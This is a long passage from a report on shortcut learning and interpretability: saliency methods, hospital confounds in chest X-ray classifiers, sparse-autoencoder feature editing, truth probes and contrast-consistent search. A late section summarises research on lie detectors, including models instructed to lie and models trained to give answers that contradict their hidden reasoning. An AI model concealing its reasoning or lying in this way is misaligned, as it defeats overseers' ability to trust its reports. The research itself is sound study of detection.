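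The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution scores for one input and wants to know how the model responds when one feature changes within a certain range. For instance, does the output depend on the pixels of a watermark? Let specificity be the chance of correctly clearing a model that does not respond, and sensitivity the chance of correctly flagging one that does, each for the least favourable model. Then, for any complete and linear method and any way of interpreting its scores,

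specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose the input is x = 1, the baseline is 0, and the model's output f(1) is 1. Completeness then fixes the feature's score at 1 − f(0). A model that outputs 1 everywhere gives the feature a score of 0. So does a model that outputs 1 at the baseline, dips in between, and rises steeply around x = 1, even though it responds to small changes in the feature. A third model, which is flat around x = 1 but outputs 0 at the baseline, gives the feature a score of 1. The score depends on the model's behaviour far from the input, but the user wants to know how the model behaves near it.

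The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with suitable piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models do not.

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. The gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes, but not whether it responds to removing a whole tag, as the horse-and-tag function above illustrates.

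Requiring a method to work even for the least favourable model is strict, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attribution scores with the effect of changing each feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around each input, could do better on simple tables of data, but no method beat guessing on images. However, the image tests treated each pixel as a feature, and the effect of one pixel may be much harder to detect than the effect of a tag.

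Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature directly and running the model many times. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this on a small scale with their edits, which measure reliance as this report defines it. But someone has to choose which feature to change, so it is easier to confirm a suspected feature this way than to find one nobody suspected.

### Attribution to regions of training images

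A heatmap of a test picture does not show where a model learned the feature it uses. In October 2025, Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, proposed a method that traces a prediction back to particular regions of particular training images. It first scores how strongly a training image supports the prediction for a test image:

S = cos(∇_θ ℓ(test), ∇_θ ℓ(train))

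Each term is the gradient of the loss on one image with respect to the model's weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that lowers the loss on the training image also lowers it on the test image. The method then computes how S changes with each pixel of the training image, which produces a heatmap of that image.

Bacha and George work through a small example with a known answer. A linear model has to learn y = x₁ + x₂ from training points that all have x₂ = 0, except for one at (0, c). For a test point (0, t), the method attributes the whole prediction to the second coordinate of that exceptional point, which is the only place the model could have learned the effect of x₂.

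They also applied the method to a ResNet-18 trained on PASCAL VOC. In a training photograph of a person and a dog, the method highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. They report that the method also revealed shortcuts, based on small patches, that ordinary heatmaps had missed.

This could help a user recognise an unfamiliar shortcut, because the same patch would appear in many of the influential training images. But the method still starts from a test image, and if that image lacks the shortcut, the most influential training images may not show it either. Adebayo and colleagues found this weakness in training-point ranking.

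### Summaries of many explanations

Another response is to look for patterns across many explanations, as SpRAy does, and describe them in words. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (September 2026), Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes tested this on sound recordings with known correlations. They paired each of five target sounds with another sound that often accompanies it, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings in which the target always came with its companion, and another on recordings without the companion.

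Their method silences or adds noise to 100-millisecond segments of a recording to find which ones affect the classifier's output. It keeps the most important tenth of the segments, and six audio-language models describe what those segments contain. A language model then condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings into a few concepts for each class. The method keeps a concept only if at least three of the six audio-language models support it.

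Bolaños and colleagues ran a separate test to confirm which classifiers had learned a shortcut, using recordings without the companion sound. Four of the five did significantly worse. For flowing liquid paired with female speech, for example, recall averaged over target and non-target recordings fell from 84.7% to 57.9%, where guessing gives 50%. The dog classifier, whose companion sound was a clock, showed no significant change.

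The method identified three of the four shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars and speaking for liquids. For birds paired with wind, it reported only "continuous sound", which might lead a user to listen to the recordings but does not identify the wind. Wind, like blur in a picture, has no sharp outline. The method also made some odd mistakes, such as reporting an explosion in applause.

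The method correctly reported no clock for the dog classifier. This matters because the method could report the concept "laughter" for a recording of applause and laughter simply because the sound is there, just as heatmaps highlighted tags that normal models did not use. The dog classifier was the only one in the study that was trained with a companion sound but did not use it as a shortcut, so the method's false alarm rate remains largely unknown.

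## Chest X-rays from different hospitals

Adebayo and colleagues added the hospital tag to their hand X-rays themselves, but ordinary X-rays carry many signs of where they were taken. Technicians place a small metal letter in the frame to mark the patient's left or right side, and hospitals use different letters, scanners and image processing. A classifier can use these signs when the hospitals differ in how many of their patients are ill.

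### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They trained an image network to detect pneumonia using the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

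They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
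| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on a mixture of the two. Yet within each hospital system it did no better than a network trained only on that system's X-rays, so the high score must come from comparisons between X-rays from different systems.

### How unequal rates make the hospital a good predictor

The labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as pneumonia, but only 1.2% of the NIH images:

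| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 |

Take a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the images with pneumonia and 20.1% of those without. If someone draws one image of each kind at random, the chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH is 0.915 × 0.799 ≈ 0.731. In those pairs the rule ranks the images correctly. In another 25.2% of pairs, both images come from the same place and the rule has to guess. Its AUC is therefore

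0.731 + ½ × 0.252 ≈ 0.857

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test images. Within either hospital system, its AUC is 0.5.

The same division of pairs explains the score of 0.931. Based on its AUC within each system, the network ranked 73% to 81% of the pairs from the same system correctly, so it must have ranked about 98% of the pairs from different systems correctly to reach that score.

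Most of the Mount Sinai images were bedside scans of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. But some of the difference in pneumonia rates came from the labelling, because the program that labelled these images also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. To that extent, knowing the hospital helped predict the label but not whether the patient had pneumonia.

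### Evidence that the networks used the hospital

A network trained to identify the hospital system that an X-ray came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The metal letters were a strong clue, but covering them would not have hidden the source. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

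This shows that the hospital is available as a feature, but not that a pneumonia classifier relies on it. To test whether one does, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and the sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. In the table below, the column for the hospital alone is calculated from the pneumonia rates, as above.

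| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC of the hospital alone | Network, same two systems | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the networks did on new images from the same two systems. Because little else had changed, this is strong evidence that the networks relied on which hospital an image came from. The evidence that this shortcut made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because the Indiana collection has only 39 images with pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for 0.732 (0.645 to 0.819) and 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

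In the first experiment, the network trained on both collections scored highest of the three in Indiana. Its drop from 0.931 to 0.815 was therefore due more to the mixed test set inflating the first figure than to harm from pooling the data.

Training a separate classifier for each hospital would not remove the problem. A network could tell X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and the pneumonia rates in the two departments were 41.1% and 32.8%, respectively. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

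### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

The pneumonia data included patients with and without the disease from each hospital system. But in early 2020, many groups built COVID-19 detectors from collections in which every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design with 408 positive images from an online repository, which had gathered them largely from figures in scientific articles, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH collection.

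They call this near worst-case confounding. Any consistent difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly, so a network that relies on one makes no errors that would push it to learn the disease itself. One common type of remedy trains a network to make its activations uninformative about the source. That fails here because the network would have to discard the diagnosis too.

DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset from sources that seemed better matched. Both its positive and its negative images came from the region of Valencia in Spain, although from different periods and partly different hospitals. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset. Half or more of their advantage over guessing had disappeared. (The announcement by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021)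 describes this as accuracy falling by half, which is not the same thing.)

The size of the network did not explain the gap, since simpler models showed it too. Infected patients with normal-looking lungs did not explain it either. The Spanish data may have included some, because its labels came from laboratory tests, but the gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

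### Heatmaps, generated images and edits

To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues first made heatmaps with a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the left-right markers, arrows drawn on the pictures, the image edges and the diaphragm. Radiologists don't normally use any of these to diagnose COVID-19.

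DeGrave and colleagues then generated counterfactual images, which show how an X-ray would look if it belonged to the other class. One network altered negative X-rays until another network could no longer distinguish them from real positives, and a second pair turned positives into negatives in the same way. The training also penalised changes that the reverse network could not undo, to keep the patient's anatomy much the same. The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease. But the networks also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

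The counterfactual images show how the two sources differ, because the networks that generated them learned from the original X-rays and not from the classifiers. The classifiers assigned the altered images to the new class, so they relied on something that had changed, but this does not show which change mattered.

DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays directly to test which features COVID-19 classifiers used. In one test, they swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-negative and a COVID-positive X-ray. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative image, but fell only from almost 100% to just under 99% for the positive one, so the marker was one of several cues. In another negative image, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they usually were in the positive images. This also raised the probability, though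 only to just under 1%. All three changes in probability were much larger than those from moving random patches of the same size. These are single examples, so they do not show how much the classifiers relied on markers across the whole dataset.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. The networks lost about half their performance on outside data, and some of the rest might depend on shortcuts that work in both datasets. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex at both sites. If more men than women were infected at both, a classifier that partly detected men would pass the outside test. This is a sound warning about testing at a second hospital, but DeGrave and colleagues did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from such shortcuts.

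They doubted that any of these models had much clinical use. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but they could not tell whether doctors used it or only researchers did.

Training can reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut if the shortcut is known and does not coincide completely with the diagnosis. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia classifier trained to ignore whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. It did better than an ordinary classifier on images from an outside hospital.

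### Chest drains and untreated patients

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be a faint line.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set for drains and found one in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, compared with 0.87 overall. (These figures do not quite fit together. If both groups shared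 the same comparison images, the overall AUC would be about 0.91.)

Reliance on drains is a likely explanation for much of the gap, since drains are conspicuous and common in the positive images. The gap alone does not prove it, because a pneumothorax that needs no drain may also be smaller and harder to see. In the same study, a network for hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, and there was no evidence that it used a shortcut. Nobody removed the drains from the chest images to see whether the scores fell.

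The drain is real evidence of a pneumothorax, so, like the lake behind a waterbird, it is spurious for some purposes and not for others. Someone searching an archive for past cases could reasonably use it. In an emergency department, the purpose is to find untreated patients, who have no drain. A classifier that has learned to rely on drains will count the absence of one as evidence against a pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that these patients are also the most at risk, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and a treated one is usually harmless.

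Testing a classifier at another hospital would probably not reveal that it relies on chest drains. The metal letters on X-rays differ between hospitals, but doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so the classifier could score well at every site and still be of little use. Testing it on untreated patients exposes the shortcut, but someone has to label which X-rays show drains.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find such groups automatically by clustering the network's activations for the pneumothorax images. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and in 84% of those in a cluster with few. The method worked less well on X-rays of bones. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) also objects that activations may not separate images by irrelevant differences, because training encourages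 networks to ignore them. In Zech and colleagues' data, however, the hospital system accounted for more of the variation in the activations than pneumonia did.

### Reading race and sex from an X-ray

Networks can also recognise patients' race from X-rays, which radiologists generally cannot do. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.95 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the training hospitals and 0.96 to 0.98 on those from other hospitals. Differences in body mass index or diagnosis explain little of this, since body mass index alone gave an AUC of at most 0.55 and diagnoses gave at most 0.61.

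These networks had been trained on race labels. In a more relevant experiment, Banerjee and colleagues started with a network trained to detect disease. They retrained only its last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with birds, to predict race. The AUC was 0.86, so the activations contained a good deal of information about race, though it may not have come from the disease training.

This result also does not show that the diagnoses rely on race. Banerjee and colleagues warn that if relying on race led a model to misdiagnose Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images could not tell. To find out whether a model does this, researchers would have to test its diagnoses. They could hardly use an edit like the marker swap, because the information about race is spread over the whole image and remains even when the image is blurred or cropped.

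Researchers can instead compare error rates between groups, but a difference may have other causes. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that two groups of patients may have different illnesses, some of which are harder to detect. The study therefore gives every group the same mix of findings and labels.

Earlier studies had found that classifiers detected pneumothorax less well in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traces much of this gap to classifiers using chest drains, rather than sex, as a shortcut. Drains were not equally common in men and women. The difference in AUC was significant with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers balanced them (p > 0.1). A small gap may remain.

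A demographic feature that a classifier relies on may carry real information. Alex DeGrave gives the example of a system that judges a patient to be elderly and infers that COVID-19 is more likely. He calls this shortcut "not wrong per se", but a doctor expects the result to reflect the lungs. A doctor who already takes the patient's age into account would count it twice.

### Shortcuts in newer medical models

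Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues found the same problem in a recently trained ResNet-50 in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2026). They used photographs of skin tumours in which coloured bandages appeared in half of the benign cases but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. The network's accuracy averaged 71.6% across the four groups (benign or malignant, with or without a bandage), but it recognised only 33.5% of malignant tumours with a bandage. The ResNet-50 is an older type of network and was pretrained on ordinary photographs, so this result does not show how large medical models behave.

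To reduce the reliance on bandages, Ahsan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them close to zero. They switched off the 1% of these numbers that correlated most strongly with bandages, then converted the rest back into activations for the unchanged last layer. With 25 labelled images per group, this raised worst-group accuracy to 74.9%. Retraining the last layer on the same images instead lowered it to 20.6%, and retraining needed 200 images per group to reach 73.0%. On AlexNet, however, retraining did better than the autoencoder with 200 images per group, reaching 66.1% compared with 58.9%.

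Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, have a related weakness. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that both general-purpose and medically adapted models can fail on particular findings despite reasonable average accuracy. Such failures need not come from a shortcut, as the subtle hip fractures illustrate.

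Published test results for products in clinical use may be too coarse to reveal either problem. In 2021, Banerjee and colleagues noted that public documents on products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration did not break results down by relevant clinical and demographic groups. An overall average would not have revealed the missed pneumothoraces in patients without drains.

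## Classifiers built on language-model activations

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of activations for each token at every layer. Researchers often train a small classifier on these activations instead of the text, because the model has already extracted many features from it. A weighted sum of them may then be enough to tell a positive film review from a negative one. But the activations also contain features other than the intended category, such as the gender of the person described or the opinion of someone mentioned in the text, and the classifier can use any feature that helps predict the labels.

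### Professors and nurses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training biographies were men and all the nurses were women, so, as in the early COVID-19 collections, no training example contradicted the spurious feature, which here was gender. The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

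On this balanced set, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Let a be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and c its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Each pair makes up half of the set, so

(a + c)/2 = 0.619 and (a + 1 − c)/2 = 0.874

This gives a ≈ 0.99 and c ≈ 0.25. When gender and profession implied different labels, the classifier chose the label that matched gender about three times out of four.

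To find out which features the classifier used, Marks and colleagues needed parts of the model that a person could interpret. Single activations rarely qualify, since each tends to respond to several unrelated things. As Ahsan and colleagues later did with skin-tumour photographs, they used sparse autoencoders. Each one writes a list of activations x as a sum of learned directions v_i:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i v_i

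Here b is a constant and f_i is the strength of direction i in the current input. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many directions as there were activations. Training minimises the squared error of the sum plus a penalty on the sizes of the f_i, so most f_i are zero for any one input. Each direction, or unit, then tends to respond to something recognisable. The sum failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

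Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each unit were set to zero, and keep the units with large effects.
2. Have a person inspect the texts that activate each unit most, and the tokens whose probability the unit affects most.
3. Set to zero the units that the person judges irrelevant to the task.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original biographies.

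The first step left 67 units. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including units that promoted words associated with women. The results on the balanced set were as follows (accuracy in per cent):

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group, profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 units removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 units removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
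| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Removing the units brought the agreement between the classifier's predictions and gender close to 50%, the level expected of a classifier that does not use gender. When Marks and colleagues instead used gender labels to choose 55 units to remove, profession accuracy was the same but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%. They could not apply SHIFT to single activations because almost none had a meaning they could recognise.

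Group DRO and last-layer retraining need examples in which the spurious feature doesn't match the label. SHIFT instead relies on a person to judge which units matter. In this experiment, the researchers made that judgement knowing that gender was the spurious feature. Someone who didn't know this might have missed some of the units. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on three language models and matched SHIFT's accuracy with fewer units and less computation.

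Other researchers have turned the test into an automated benchmark. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a program trains a probe for the spurious feature and removes the units that contribute most to that probe. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) defines the score as 1 if removing these units restores all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation and 0 if it restores none. The benchmark measures how well an autoencoder isolates a feature that someone has already labelled, not whether a person could discover the feature by inspecting the units.

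### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

If a sparse autoencoder's units correspond to meaningful features, a probe trained on them might be more accurate than one trained on the original activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no tasks, mainly with activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, which was an autoencoder probe for only 14 tasks. Including autoencoder probes among the options slightly lowered the average test result. It also did not help on average when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

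Autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language. Spurious units explained part of this. For example, in a task to detect the phrase "living room", one of the eight selected units responded to objects and materials for scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues had another language model rank the units by relevance, then kept only the top one. This raised the AUC on the altered texts by 0.024 for this task and 0.052 for a second, but a third task seemed to require all eight units. They also found that simple methods without an autoencoder could reveal spurious features in the datasets.

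More recent autoencoders have not overturned this result. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports a training method that improves probes on autoencoder features when they are tested on unfamiliar data, but probes on the original activations still do better.

Whitening can also improve plain probes. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) transforms the activations before fitting a probe, so that all directions vary equally and are uncorrelated. This reduced reliance on spurious features without anyone having to identify them. In the terms of the planted-feature experiments, whitening removes differences in amplification but does not change how well each feature predicts the label. It is therefore unclear why whitening would lead a probe to use profession rather than gender when both fit every example.

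The case for sparse autoencoders therefore depends more on letting people inspect the features a classifier uses than on improving its accuracy. Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison does not contradict the biography result, because a plain probe trained on male professors and female nurses sees no female professors or male nurses from which to learn that gender and profession differ.

### Truth probes and negated statements

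A truth probe is meant to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Researchers fit it to the activations at the last token of statements labelled true or false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this with about 6,000 statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data, to check whether it had learned something more general than facts about its training topics.

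Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and obtained accuracies of 69% to 97% on the omitted topics. They then tested negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At one of the three layers they tested, accuracy was 82.1% on scientific facts but 37.3% on negated ones. Across three layers and two topics, five of the six results on negated statements were worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific facts from 37.3% to only 56.8%.

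An accuracy well below 50% suggests that a probe uses a feature that correlates with truth in ordinary statements and with falsehood in negated ones. The probability of the text could be such a feature. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, so a language model assigns a high probability to "France" as the ending of "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations.

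Levinstein and Herrmann list other features that researchers could mistake for truth, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easily verified online". Better training data can rule out some of these. But the data will always be biased towards statements that people can verify, because researchers can't label the others. If some labels repeat a common error, a probe for common belief will score higher than a probe for truth.

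### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method that needs no truth labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe assigns the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

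The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Before training, researchers standardise the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can achieve the minimum of this loss by encoding any yes/no feature of the questions, so the loss does not single out truth. For example, a probe that outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for all others, has zero loss on every question. The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute these outputs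 from the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on film reviews, using activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each contrast pair contained the same review, labelled positive in one prompt and negative in the other. CCS classified the reviews well with ordinary prompts. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their starting weights, identified the added word perfectly. Two simpler unsupervised methods also identified the word.

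In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly positive or negative opinion from a character called Alice. The probes learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, which may have made her opinion more prominent. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. In another experiment, the prompts described Alice's views only in general terms, yet almost half of the CCS probes predicted her opinion on texts about companies.

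Plots of the activations showed that the language model represented both the sentiment of the review and Alice's opinion. Her opinion separated the texts more clearly, so the probe learned to detect it instead of the intended feature, sentiment. Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar problem with simple facts and their negations. Their CCS probes had low losses but accuracies of only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probes had mainly learned to detect negation.

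### Evidence for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark argue that better training data can produce probes that detect something close to truth. They trained probes on simple statements and their opposites, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". With the two larger LLaMA-2 models, these probes were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words, which differ from the training statements in both topic and wording.

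Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on non-factual texts with likely or unlikely endings to check whether their truth probes merely detected probable text. These new probes did well on datasets where true statements were also probable, but worse than guessing on some datasets where true statements were improbable. Probability alone therefore could not explain how well the truth probes transferred.

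They also tested whether the model's answers depended on the directions they had found. One simple direction is the difference between the average activations of true and false statements:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

The researchers added a probe's direction, θ, to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards calling them true. They also subtracted θ from the activations of true statements and measured the shift towards false. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labelled the altered statements as confidently as real examples of the opposite label. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction from statements about cities and their negations had effects on the Spanish statements of 0.85 when added and 0.97 when subtracted. The direction from logistic regression on the same data had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although both probes classified the statements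 about equally well. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore use directions that the model relies on to very different degrees.

The intervention does not prove that the direction represents truth. A direction derived from the likely and unlikely texts also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, possibly because truth and probability correlated at 0.95 in the Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from common belief.

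Later papers disagree about why probes fail on negations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) attributes the failures to the language models, and argues that simple probes can find a truth direction when a model represents truth consistently. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts in layers 4 to 10 almost completely reversed true and false for negated facts, while those in middle layers worked on both kinds of fact. That reversal cannot directly explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, which came from the last nine layers of a 60-layer model.

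*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one dataset often failed on another, especially when probes trained on the two datasets had very different directions.

### Lie detectors under role-play

A language model can give a false answer to a question it would answer correctly in an ordinary conversation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual questions while instructing them to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

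Each true answer came with the ordinary assistant prompt and each false one with a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. They then built three conflict tests:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains examples that reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more probable than the true one.
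- Persona belief: the prompt states that a character privately believes something false.
- Compliance: the true answer breaks a formatting instruction. When the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, "(13)" is true but disobedient, while "[11]" is false but obedient.

The table gives the AUC for some probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A value near 0 means the probe ranks false answers above true ones.

| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
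|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test, and the exception failed elsewhere. In their training data, true or honest answers usually also followed instructions. The new probe's training data combined simple facts with questions on which the prompt told the model to answer wrongly, so that the true answer to those questions was a disobedient and improbable response.

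Its perfect scores on the conflict tests are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say, because they designed its training data to separate these features. The 0.976 on the character prompts is better evidence, though not fully independent, because the true answer is disobedient and improbable there too. Other confounding features probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three conflict tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

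*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models instructed to lie and found that detection was better on more capable models. But the activation probes did much worse on 13 models trained to give answers that contradicted their hidden reasoning. A detector that read this reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the study selected models whose reasoning revealed what they concealed.

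### Control tasks and removing a feature

A probe can also score well because it learns the task from its own labels, without much help from the language model. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe has to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adverb. Grammar is no help with these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Its selectivity is

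selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On this kind of task, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones of similar accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Activations usually identify the word, which could make even random labels easier to learn. The paper's own type of probe scored 74.5% on the control task, which uses random labels, and 19.8 percentage points higher on the real task. That gap made the probe look unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite.

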